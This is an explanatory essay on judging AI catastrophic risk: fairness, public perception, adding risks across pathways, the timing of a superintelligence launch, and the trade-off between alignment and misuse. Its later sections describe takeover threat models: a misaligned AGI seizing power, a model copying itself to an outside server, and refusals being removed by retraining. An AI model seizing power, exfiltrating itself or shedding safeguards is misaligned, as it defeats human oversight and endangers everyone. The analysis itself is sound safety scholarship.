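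### Whether one person's gain can justify another's risk

Standard risk analysis allows an activity if its total benefits outweigh its total risks. Hansson objects that this treats people as containers for benefits and harms, so that a large enough gain for one person can justify any risk to another. In his example, a polluting plant benefits Sweden as a whole, but its neighbours bear all the health risk and receive only a small share of the money.

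Hansson also describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send him, to avoid treating one person unfairly. A critic can answer that this refusal would probably kill about ten people, who have rights too. The case shows that fairness can be a reason against the choice with the fewest expected deaths, but it doesn't show how many additional deaths would outweigh that reason.

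For Hansson, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, although other considerations can override it. He looks for a rule that says when, and works through five candidates:

1. A greater benefit to anyone justifies the risk. This is the standard approach, which would allow the Swedish plant.
2. The benefit must go to the person exposed. Under this rule, one resident could stop all car traffic, because strangers' driving endangers her and does nothing for her.
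3. People may also share a risk if each gains from the system that creates it. This permits driving, since those who face danger from other cars can drive too, but it doesn't let people trade different risks.
4. People may exchange different risks if the whole system works to each person's advantage. You might live near a factory whose products you don't use, while someone else lives near the factory that supplies you. But this rule would also allow a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
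5. The system must also be equitable, so that each person receives a fair share of its advantages. Hansson offers this as a preliminary proposal.

The main objection to a strong right not to be put at risk is that nearly every large decision endangers somebody. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop another from heating a house with coal, and the second could stop the first from driving. Refusing to act can also leave people exposed to dangers that the action would have reduced. Exempting risks below some probability might save the right, but Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, finds no principled place to set the threshold in a tradition that counts the theft of a penny as a violation of rights.

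Hansson's last rule addresses the veto problem by requiring that the whole system give each person a fair deal. The example portfolio roughly shows how demanding this is for AI. Loss of control gives each person a 0.1% yearly chance of dying. At the illustrative value of $10 million per death, each person would need a benefit worth $10,000 a year to offset that risk, well over half of the world's yearly output per person. For biological misuse, the average person's risk is one in 4 million, and the matching benefit is $2.50. If all the deaths from an attack would occur in a known region of 100 million people, each person there would need $200.

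By these sums, cheaper goods or slightly better medicine could plausibly compensate most people for the risk of misuse. But to compensate them for the risk of loss of control in years of life alone, AI would have to prevent about 8 million deaths a year, or roughly one in eight deaths worldwide. An optimist may think this possible, but Hansson's rule would also require the gains to reach the people who bear the risk, including those who never use AI.

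Basing the price on what each person would pay to avoid danger raises a problem of fairness, because poorer people can pay less and so endangering them appears to cost the least. Using one price for everyone avoids that result, but it doesn't settle what counts as an equitable system or who has the authority to accept the bargain on behalf of 8 billion people.

### Public attitudes as values or mistakes

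Since nobody can ask everyone for consent, decision-makers might look to public attitudes instead. Research finds that people judge dangers by much more than the number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, whose work Willis and colleagues summarise, identified two broad dimensions of these judgments. The first, dread, covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic, unfair, involuntary or threatening to future generations. The second, unfamiliarity, covers dangers that are new, hard to observe, delayed in their effects or poorly understood by science. People tend to see dreaded hazards as riskier and to want stricter regulation of them. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) argued that well-intended policies may fail if regulators don't understand such reactions.

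Loss of control fits almost every item on both lists, but it wasn't the public's main concern in polls from a few years ago. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated from a 2023 poll that 42% of people would choose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 8% for a pandemic and 4% for AI. More people expected AI to do more good than harm (48%) than expected the reverse (31%). Open questions let people name more than one cause, and Rethink Priorities (2024) cites an earlier survey in which about 7% of US respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI unprompted. These figures predate the AI incidents of 2026, so they may understate current concern.

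Public concern also changes with events. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who call the spread of infectious diseases a major threat fell by 7 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, as the COVID-19 emergency receded. The long-run danger did not fall in the same way, since Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers the same six dangers as the assessment by Willis and colleagues, so officials can compare public views of each danger with the evidence for it.

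When the public and experts rank risks differently, the public is not necessarily mistaken. In 1987, as Ann Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions*, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. The public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and put chemical waste disposal and water pollution highest. One tradition treats any such gap as the public's mistake, on the view that experts deal in real risks and the public in emotional and irrational ones. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes this view as part of a polarised conflict that calls for a new approach.

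Better information should correct someone who believes that radon rarely kills. But another person could know the death rates and still object more to chemical waste on grounds of consent and fairness, because a company imposes it on the neighbours while radon seeps naturally into homes. One way to distinguish factual mistakes from value judgements is to give people the best estimates and ask them to rank the risks again, as the deliberative ranking method does. If a ranking changes, it probably rested on a factual mistake; otherwise it more likely expresses a value.

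The same test applies to beliefs about AI. A majority can be wrong about whether AI is the most likely cause of extinction, because that is a factual question. But whether a developer may impose a 0.1% yearly risk on people who never agreed to it is not a factual question, so the public's answer carries weight that technical expertise alone can't replace.

People sometimes disagree with experts because they doubt the experts' reliability, rather than because they hold different values or have made an error. Hansson notes that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the danger. A person who doubts a developer's reassuring estimate may be responding sensibly to the developer's financial interest in the product. The way to address such doubt is to provide better evidence or an independent assessor rather than to teach the person about probability.

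Large numbers, however, do seem to produce real errors. Slovic describes "psychic numbing", in which each further increase in the size of a tragedy produces a smaller emotional response. Few people would defend this numbing if someone pointed it out, so it is a poor reason to give loss of control a lower weight.

Societies spend far more per life on rescuing known victims, such as trapped miners, than on prevention that saves unknown people. Hansson finds this difference hard to defend because the suffering is the same, though he sketches an argument that we owe more to identified people. With AI, the same preference could lead societies to put protecting a hospital whose patients have already died in a cyberattack ahead of safeguards against biological weapons, whose beneficiaries nobody can name.

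### Reporting distribution beside the total

Building fairness into the expected death total makes that total harder to interpret. If an analyst tripled the weight on deaths of people who never consented to the risk, and most victims of biological misuse fell into that group, its 2,000 expected deaths would become nearly 6,000. A reader couldn't tell whether the danger had grown or the analyst had applied a weight. Adding another multiplier for dread would partly count the same concern twice, because dread already includes involuntary and unfair exposure.

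*Technical Note—Measuring Equity in Public Risk* provides separate measures of ex ante and ex post equity to use alongside the number of deaths. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, compare whole distributions of possible deaths and examine which principles for ranking them are compatible. Keeney's result shows that some attractive principles conflict, which is a reason to show readers the distribution before reducing it to a score.

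A report on the example portfolio could look like this, with invented shares for deaths outside the developer's country:

| Pathway (all figures invented) | Expected deaths per year | Average person's yearly risk | Deaths if it happens | Share of deaths abroad | Who intends the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 2,000 | 1 in 4 million | 1 million | 80% | A terrorist |
| Cyberattack | 50 | 1 in 160 million | 1,000 | 10% | A criminal or a state |
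| Loss of control | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 96% | No human |

The averages in the table can still hide a heavily exposed minority, so the report should also give the risk to the most exposed group that analysts can identify. It should state who benefits and whether anyone has consulted the people at risk.

Readers can use these shares to test whether a weight affects a decision. Suppose the developer's government counts a death abroad as half a death at home. Biological misuse then falls to 1,200 weighted deaths a year, the cyberattack to 47.5 and loss of control to about 4.2 million, so the ranking stays the same.

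The choice of what to fund can be more sensitive to how deaths abroad are weighted. Suppose $10 million would prevent either 30 expected deaths a year from biological misuse or 25 from cyberattacks, with the same shares abroad as in the table. If every death counts equally, the money should go to biological misuse. If deaths abroad count half, the weighted totals are 18 for biological misuse and 23.75 for cyberattacks, so the money should go to preventing cyberattacks. The choice switches when a death abroad counts for about 77% of one at home. A government that funds the cyber programme on these figures because it protects more of its own citizens should have to state that reason.

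## Adding pathways into a total risk

People are exposed to every pathway at once, so they may care more about the chance that any of them leads to catastrophe than about which is largest. The law sometimes requires developers to consider the total too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring. A developer that rates its hazards one at a time has addressed only the first requirement.

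### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The easiest way to find the chance of at least one catastrophe is to work out the chance of none. If the pathways are independent, so that one happening makes the others no more or less likely, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the chances of escaping each. The combined probability is the rest:

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

In the example portfolio, the chance of a year without biological misuse is 99.8%, and the chance of a year without loss of control is 99.9%. Multiplying the two gives 99.7002%, so the chance of at least one happening is 0.2998% a year. Adding the two risks, 0.2% and 0.1%, gives 0.3%. The difference is the chance that both happen in the same year, which addition counts twice.

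The same method works across years. If the rates stay constant, the chance of ten years without either catastrophe is 0.997002 multiplied by itself ten times, or 97.04%. The ten-year risk is therefore about 3%. The error from simple addition grows with the period and with the size of the risks:

| Period (all figures invented) | Biological misuse or loss of control | By simple addition | Any of the three pathways | By simple addition |
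|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2998% | 0.3% | 5.28% | 5.3% |
| 10 years | 2.96% | 3% | 42% | 53% |
| 100 years | 26% | 30% | 99.6% | 530% |

Constant rates are a strong assumption for AI, where models and safeguards change every few months. The longer figures also assume that we know the rate. In the earlier case, the yearly probability was equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.1%. If the true rate stays constant, the risk over a century is 10% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one, which averages to 38%. Using the average rate of 0.6% a year would overstate the risk at 45%, because it treats the years as independent, when a safe first decade would be evidence for the lower rate.

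### Why removing the larger risk can do more than its size suggests

When risks are large, the value of removing one of them depends on the others. In an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of two independent risks with probabilities of 10% and 90%. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or 91%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total by 1 percentage point, to 90%, while removing the 90% risk lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. Removing the larger risk therefore reduces the total 81 times as much, although that risk is only nine times as likely.

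The reason is that removing the smaller risk only helps if the larger one doesn't strike anyway, and it fails to strike only one time in ten. In general, removing risk $i$ lowers the total by

$$p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

The reductions of 1 and 81 points add up to 82, which is 9 short of the total. Those 9 points are the chance that both catastrophes would have happened, and only removing both risks eliminates them. The smaller risk in Ord's example therefore becomes a better investment once somebody has removed the 90% risk, because removing it then lowers the total by 10 points instead of 1. Two funders working on different risks can make each other's work more valuable.

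When risks are small, equal cuts to any of them lower the total by almost the same amount. The difference is larger in a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, where one risk has a survival probability of 80% and work on it raises overall survival by about 24% more than work on another risk. Risks of 20% and 1% would produce that figure, since cutting the first by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.99 points, while the same cut to the second lowers it by 0.8. Elga agrees that the difference is modest when each risk is below 10%. In the example portfolio, cutting the yearly probability of biological misuse lowers the combined probability of misuse and loss of control by almost exactly as much as an equal cut to loss of control.

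Over a long period, small yearly risks can accumulate enough for the effect to return. At the top of its range, 2% a year, loss of control would have an 87% chance of happening within a century, compared with 18% for biological misuse. Removing biological misuse for the whole century would lower the combined risk by 2.4 percentage points, while removing loss of control would lower it by 71. The second reduction is about 30 times the first, although the yearly probability of loss of control is only ten times that of biological misuse.

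Ord's result concerns existential catastrophes, which can happen only once. It doesn't carry over to summed expected harm when disasters can repeat. Preventing biological misuse reduces expected deaths by 2,000 a year whether or not a cyberattack also happens. It would save nobody in a year when loss of control had already killed everyone, but in the example portfolio that correction is only two expected deaths.

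### Pathways that happen together

All these sums assume independence. Without it, the chance of at least one of two events is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

and the last term can be anything from zero to the smaller of the two probabilities. For two risks of 10% each, that makes a large difference:

| Relationship between the two risks | Total risk | Total after removing one | Fall |
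|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| They are independent | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% | None |

In the bottom row, preventing one catastrophe does not change the chance of at least one catastrophe, though it may still save many lives. If the two share a cause, removing it would eliminate the whole 10%. AI pathways could easily share causes. For example, poor security at a developer could allow both a criminal to steal a model and a misaligned model to copy itself to an outside server.

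The formula also implies that the total is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of them all, for any number of pathways and any kind of dependence. The total is therefore between 0.2% and 0.3% a year for biological misuse and loss of control, and between 5% and 5.3% for all three pathways. Even a completely wrong assumption about dependence would change the portfolio's yearly probability only slightly.

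Expected deaths can change much more. Suppose that half of all biological attacks came with a cyberattack that disabled hospitals and doubled the deaths to 2 million. The expected deaths from biological misuse would rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. Reporting only the probability would hide this increase, because the chance of at least one of these two disasters would fall from 5.19% to 5.1% as more of them happened together.

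### How nuclear regulators combine unequal estimates

Nuclear engineers have added up risks like this for decades. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they trace the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each would occur and add the results. The hazards include broken equipment inside the plant, fires and earthquakes. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) consider the addition mathematically correct because the hazards are independent, but they are concerned that the estimates differ in quality.

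Engineers usually model internal failures in detail, but often take shortcuts with fires and earthquakes that make the risk look larger than it is. A fire model might leave out equipment that would put the fire out. Tracing every cable in a plant is laborious, so analysts sometimes give no credit to safety systems whose cables they haven't located. Such caution does little harm when the aim is to show that a hazard is minor. It causes trouble when someone adds the cautious figure to realistic ones, as in this invented plant with a limit of 10:

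| Hazard (all figures invented) | Reported core damage per 100,000 reactor-years | Realistic figure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal failures | 2 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1 |
| Fires | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 5 |

A manager who reads the reported column will think fires cause two thirds of the risk and may spend the maintenance budget on preventing them, although internal failures are just as dangerous. Suppose the operator then asks to inspect its pumps less often, which would add 2 to the figure for internal failures. The reported total would be 11, and a regulator who looked only at that number would refuse, even though the realistic total would be 7. If the shortcuts had made fires look safer than they are, the regulator could instead approve a dangerous change.

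Drouin and colleagues therefore want operators to show the result for every hazard alongside the total and to explain where the estimates are biased. Regulators need more explanation when the total is close to the limit. A bias in the fire estimate hardly matters if the total is far below the limit, but near the limit it can determine whether the plant appears to meet it. If a plant exceeds the limit only because a rough model uses cautious assumptions, the operator can replace that model with a more realistic one. Operators also can't add up component importance scores that come from separate models for fires, earthquakes and internal failures.

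The guidance also has rules for leaving out a hazard. Analysts can omit one that is physically impossible, such as an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Otherwise, they may have to show that even its worst credible outcome would add a negligible amount to the total risk. If an AI developer omits a pathway because nobody knows how to estimate its risk, the developer has met neither condition.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, in *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), also warns that assessments for sites with several reactors and stores of spent fuel may count different events. One might measure damage to a reactor core and another damage to fuel in a storage pool. This problem is much worse for AI pathways. A single reactor's total has a clear meaning because every hazard in it leads to core damage, whereas the 5.28% in the example portfolio covers everything from a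 thousand deaths to the death of everyone.

Unequal caution can distort an AI total just as it does a reactor's:

| Figures used (all invented) | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates for both | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Upper bound for biological misuse only | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.50% |
| Upper bound for loss of control only | 0.2% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Means for both, if each range is log-uniform | 0.22% | 0.33% | 0.55% |

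Loss of control seems to account for about nine tenths of the total in the third row, compared with a third in the first row. A safety team could produce the third row without meaning to mislead anyone if it is cautious about the pathway it understands least.

The last row is the best choice for a single total because means, unlike medians, can be added. Combining the two medians, as in the first row, gives 0.30%, but the median of the total is about 0.36% if both ranges are log-uniform and the errors are unrelated. Adding upper bounds overstates the risk, since the two pathways are unlikely to both be at their worst.

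Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. James Fodor challenges that figure in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020). Ord himself cautions that the purpose of his estimates for the separate pathways "is to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). A total can't be much more exact than its largest component, so it is better to read one in six as somewhere near 10% than to rely on it for a close decision.

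### Which technology should come first

Some decisions change several pathways at once, so a fair comparison weighs the total risk of each strategy. Baum and Barrett apply this to the decision to launch a superintelligence. The system might cause a catastrophe, but if its goals were safe, it might prevent many others. In their view, the choice depends on both the dangers of the system and the dangers of not launching it.

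The order in which technologies arrive can matter for the same reason. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence that worked as intended could help people manage the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do much less to make superintelligence safe.

Suppose, using invented figures, that developing superintelligence carries a one-off 10% risk of catastrophe and developing another technology carries a 5% risk. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it cuts the second risk to 0.5%. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.995, or 10.45%. If the other technology comes first, people face both risks in full, and the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%.

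That comparison leaves out what safety researchers could do with the extra time. If developing the other technology first gave them enough years to halve the risk from superintelligence to 5%, that order would have a total risk of 9.75% and become the safer choice. The two orders are equally risky if the delay cuts the risk from superintelligence to about 5.7%. People who agree on every danger can therefore still disagree about the order if they expect safety research to progress at different rates.

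### When to take a one-off risk

Bostrom's book also distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts, as the risk of an asteroid impact does. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, comes from a single move out of that situation, and waiting doesn't add to it. The example portfolio treats loss of control as a state risk by giving it a yearly probability. But if nearly all the danger came from one decision to launch a much more powerful system, most of the risk could fall on the day of the launch, and there would be little of it in a decade without one.

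*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) calculates how long to wait before deploying AGI when delay makes deployment safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers. The model assumes that a successful superintelligence would end those dangers. The same reasoning could apply to a geoengineering project that would permanently reduce climate risk but might go badly wrong.

Let $b$ be the background risk of extinction per year, and let $r(t)$ be the transition risk if the launch happens after $t$ years. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so its overall chance is

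$$S(t) = e^{-bt}\,\bigl(1 - r(t)\bigr)$$

Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research raises the second factor by a larger percentage each year than the background risk takes off the first. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal. If the transition risk starts at $r_0$ and shrinks at a constant rate $k$, that moment comes when the risk has fallen to

$$r^* = \frac{b}{b+k}$$

and the best delay is

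$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{r_0}{r^*}$$

In an invented case, the transition risk is 10% today and falls by a tenth each year, while the background risk is 0.3% a year. Then $k$ is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, $r^*$ is 2.8%, and the best delay is about 12 years. In the first year, waiting cuts the transition risk by 1 percentage point and adds only 0.3 points of background risk. By year 12, another year of research cuts the transition risk by only 0.28 points, which is less than the background risk added by waiting.

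| Launch after (all figures invented) | Background risk by then | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 years | 1.5% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 12 years | 3.5% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 20 years | 5.8% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 30 years | 8.6% | 0.4% | 9.0% |
| 50 years | 13.9% | 0.05% | 14.0% |

The exact year matters little, since any delay between 8 and 18 years gives a total risk within half a point of the lowest. But waiting 50 years would be worse than launching today, even though the launch itself would carry almost no risk by then.

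The background risk in this case is close to the 0.2998% from the example portfolio, but the two aren't interchangeable. The background risk in the model includes only dangers as bad as a failed transition, so it excludes the portfolio's biological misuse, which kills a million people. It also excludes loss of control if that is the risk the launch would bring.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

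| Change to the invented case | Best delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 12 years |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year | 22 years |
| Background risk of 1% a year | About 1 year |
| Transition risk of 50% today | 27 years |
| Transition risk of 2% today | None |
| Transition risk shrinks by 30% a year | 7 years |
| Transition risk shrinks by 2% a year | None |
| Success removes only half of the background risk | 19 years |

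The delay is shorter when safety research progresses either quickly or very slowly, because the work is soon done in the first case and waiting adds too little safety to justify the exposure in the second. The second result is troubling because the best choice in the model is then to take a 10% risk of extinction immediately. This follows from the assumption that the background risk will last until someone launches a superintelligence. A constant background risk would eventually kill everyone, so in this model even a very dangerous launch is better than waiting forever. Someone who thinks that people could lower the background risk by other means, such as arms control or better vaccines, has good reason to reject that conclusion.

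Uncertainty about progress also affects the best delay. Suppose the transition risk is equally likely to shrink by a tenth a year or never to shrink at all. A decision-maker who had to commit to a date today should then choose a delay of about 6 years, half the original answer.

Binder also points out that different actors would choose different launch dates. A government that fears nuclear war faces a higher background risk than humanity does, because a war could destroy its country without causing extinction. With $k$ at 0.1 and a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the transition risk is about 1%. A government that put its own background risk at 1% a year would launch at 9%. Spreading a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to everyone. If researchers published one that cut the transition risk from 12% to 8%, that government might launch immediately,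 whereas a more patient actor would keep making the system safer.

### Counting the deaths that happen anyway

In 2026, Nick Bostrom returned to the question of how long to delay superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time considering only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so people may also die because of a delay. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

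His simplest model assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, roughly what they would have if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

When people can wait for safety research, the best delay in his model is

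$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{r_0\,(m_0 + k)}{m_0 - m_1}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the value inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. In the case worked above, with a transition risk of 10% that shrinks by a tenth a year, that value is 0.54. The delay of 12 years disappears. Waiting would begin to pay only if the transition risk today were above about 19%, and even at 50% the best delay would be 9 years, compared with 27 in the earlier model.

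The two models contain the same AI system and the same safety research, but their answers differ because the background danger is extinction, at 0.3% a year, in one and each person's own death, at 2.5% a year, in the other. The second model also leaves out people who haven't been born, who would lose nothing from a delay but would never live if humanity went extinct. Bostrom notes that a paper he wrote in 2003 reached a very different result because it counted future generations, for whom even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

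People alive now would also disagree with each other. With a starting risk of 50% and the same rate of progress, Bostrom's formula implies that a person with five years left should want a launch today, while a person with sixty years left should want a delay of about 13 years. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are sick or old, would usually favour an earlier date. That argument is hard to reconcile with the case for consent, since the young would bear a risk so that others could escape death.

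More detailed versions of his model shift the dates. Giving less weight to years in the far future generally favours waiting, but it favours launching sooner if life after a launch would be much better than life now. He expects safety research to go fastest once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. If safety tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, a rule for responding to their results does better than any fixed date.

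*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in an online discussion complained that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would still quote it in support of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that looking only at existing people is the correct approach, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. His reply is consistent with the paper, which says it doesn't support any particular policy. It also means that nobody should use the 97% figure as a limit on acceptable risk.

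Bostrom's practical warnings apply to both models. A pause could move development to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or it could let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. In the invented case, a 12-year delay that goes to plan reduces the total risk from 10% to 6.3%. But if the delay had more than about an 8% chance of handing the launch to a reckless developer whose transition risk is 50%, it would leave humanity in more danger than launching today.

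## Judging measures that lower one risk and raise another

A risk-risk trade-off is a choice in which a measure lowers one risk and raises another. An example is a delay that makes a launch safer but may let a reckless developer launch first. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a way to analyse such choices in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). In their terms, the target risk is the danger a measure aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger it increases.

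Car airbags are a simple case. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) cites 1997 government figures showing that passenger airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about five lives saved for each one lost, but the children were killed by a measure that protected adults. Weaker airbags would have protected more children and fewer adults. Putting children in the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the person in front of them could protect both groups. Graham and Wiener call an option that reduces several risks together a risk-superior move.

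Their book distinguishes four types of trade-off, which Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), summarises in a review. The AI examples here are illustrations:

| Type | Kind of harm | People harmed | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A developer blocks requests for help with weapons, and attackers switch to a rival's model |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Training a model to obey lowers the risk of loss of control but makes misuse easier |
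| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Hospitals in one country improve their defences, and criminals attack hospitals abroad |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Surveillance against terrorists lets a government persecute its critics |

Looking back on the book, Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, lists the features that make two risks hard to compare. They lead to five questions:

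1. **How large is each harm, and what kind of harm is it?** A measure may save lives but take away people's freedom, and someone then has to decide how the two compare.
2. **How probable is each?** Eating more fish exposes people to pollutants that can cause cancer, but Esty reports that this risk is minute beside the reduction in heart disease from a diet lower in fat.
3. **Who bears it?** With airbags, children bore a risk that mostly benefited others.
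4. **When does it occur?** Putting less chlorine in drinking water could prevent cancers years from now but cause outbreaks of waterborne disease within weeks.
5. **How certain is it?** One side of the trade-off may rest on records or trials and the other only on an argument.

Regulators often overlook countervailing risks because those risks are somebody else's responsibility. Wiener compares regulators to hospital specialists who may prescribe a drug without knowing what a colleague has learned about the patient's allergies. An AI developer has a similar problem if one team counts the weapons requests it blocks and another measures how readily the model accepts correction. Either team could meet its own target in a way that makes the other's harder to meet.

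People can also use countervailing risks as an excuse to avoid regulation. Esty reports that many environmentalists saw proposals for risk analysis as a covert way to deregulate. A developer could similarly cite a speculative danger to avoid paying for a safeguard. Wiener accepts that some people exaggerate these trade-offs, and thinks three decades of risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm. A countervailing risk therefore needs as much evidence as the risk the safeguard would reduce.

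### Whether obedient AI is easier to misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the trade-off that matters most for the two main AI pathways. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually every kind of intellectual work. Their argument has four steps:

1. An aligned AI system, in the narrow sense used here, pursues whatever the people who build or use it want.
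2. A misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe by taking power. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system capable of dominating humanity would have a reason to do it whatever it ultimately wanted.
3. An aligned AGI would be just as powerful, but it would serve whoever controls it. Those people could use it to seize control of a country or of the whole world.
4. Misuse on that scale requires a system that follows instructions. Nobody can carry out a long plan with an AGI that keeps pursuing something else.

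Better alignment therefore makes step 2 less likely and step 3 more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a dilemma and ask which of the methods researchers actually use would produce it.

| Method | How it works | How it could affect misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI model rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer | A more helpful and honest model gives better answers to dangerous requests, and someone can use the same training to remove its refusals |
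| Representation engineering | Designers alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty | The same technique can make a model less honest |
| Corrigibility | The system lets people correct it | A malicious person in control can redirect it too |
| Robustness | The system behaves consistently even when it receives unusual or hostile inputs | It may resist jailbreaks, and there is no obvious direct route from this work to misuse |

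Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes misuse harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a small amount of further training can undo these refusals. They add that a model never trained to be helpful or honest would be much less dangerous, even if it never refused anything.

How much a method adds to misuse depends on who can apply it. Anyone who can use a model can try a jailbreak. Retraining requires the developer's permission or a copy of the weights, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings. The developer's staff have all of these. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore want safety tests to cover misuse by designers and people who have stolen the weights, as well as by users. A government or a dictator could also force designers to retrain a safe system for harmful purposes.

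One weakness in the argument is that it uses a useless model as the point of comparison. Such a model is hard to misuse, but no company would sell one. Developers train models to be helpful because customers pay for it, so a safety team considering one more alignment method usually starts with a model that already follows instructions well. Adding that method could increase misuse only slightly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative and acknowledge that they looked at only a few techniques.

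They also give several reasons why the tension isn't inevitable. An AGI aligned with a small group could harm everyone else, but this risk wouldn't arise if it were aligned with every being whose interests matter morally. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power, yet follow instructions too unreliably for anyone to carry out a complicated plan with it. Conversely, a partly aligned system might obey just long enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still be prone to seizing power later.

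Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its controllers' present goals but doesn't update when those goals change, which makes it harder to misuse over a long period but more likely to become misaligned. A dynamically aligned system updates its goals to match its controllers', even if they turn malicious. Researchers might also reduce the risk of a takeover without making systems more obedient, by building systems with limited goals. For example, the goal "have fun tonight" gives a system much less reason to accumulate power than "maximize pleasure" does.

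These possibilities are less reassuring in practice, because anyone with a system's weights can try to retrain it, even if its designers aligned it with everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in robustness and in AI control, which means methods for keeping a system safe even if it tries to undermine its safeguards. They also favour what they call uniform improvements, mostly social measures that should lower one risk without raising the other. These include slowing races between developers, having outside assessors check systems before release, and imposing legal liability for harm.

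Even if alignment always made misuse easier, they say, it could still be worth pursuing, depending on how much it changed each risk. The philosophical argument can therefore establish that there is a trade-off, but not how to decide it.

### Publishing a model's weights

The case against publishing the weights of a powerful model is that misusers can then remove its refusals and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them or cut off their access. The decision is also permanent, because nobody can recall every copy. If the developer discovers a month later that the model can help design a pathogen, it can fix its own service but not the copies people have already downloaded.

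The strongest argument for publishing model weights is that keeping them secret leaves the most powerful models in a few hands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard concentrated power as a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse, since people are best placed to subjugate others when they have capabilities nobody else can match. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers study safety without a company's permission.

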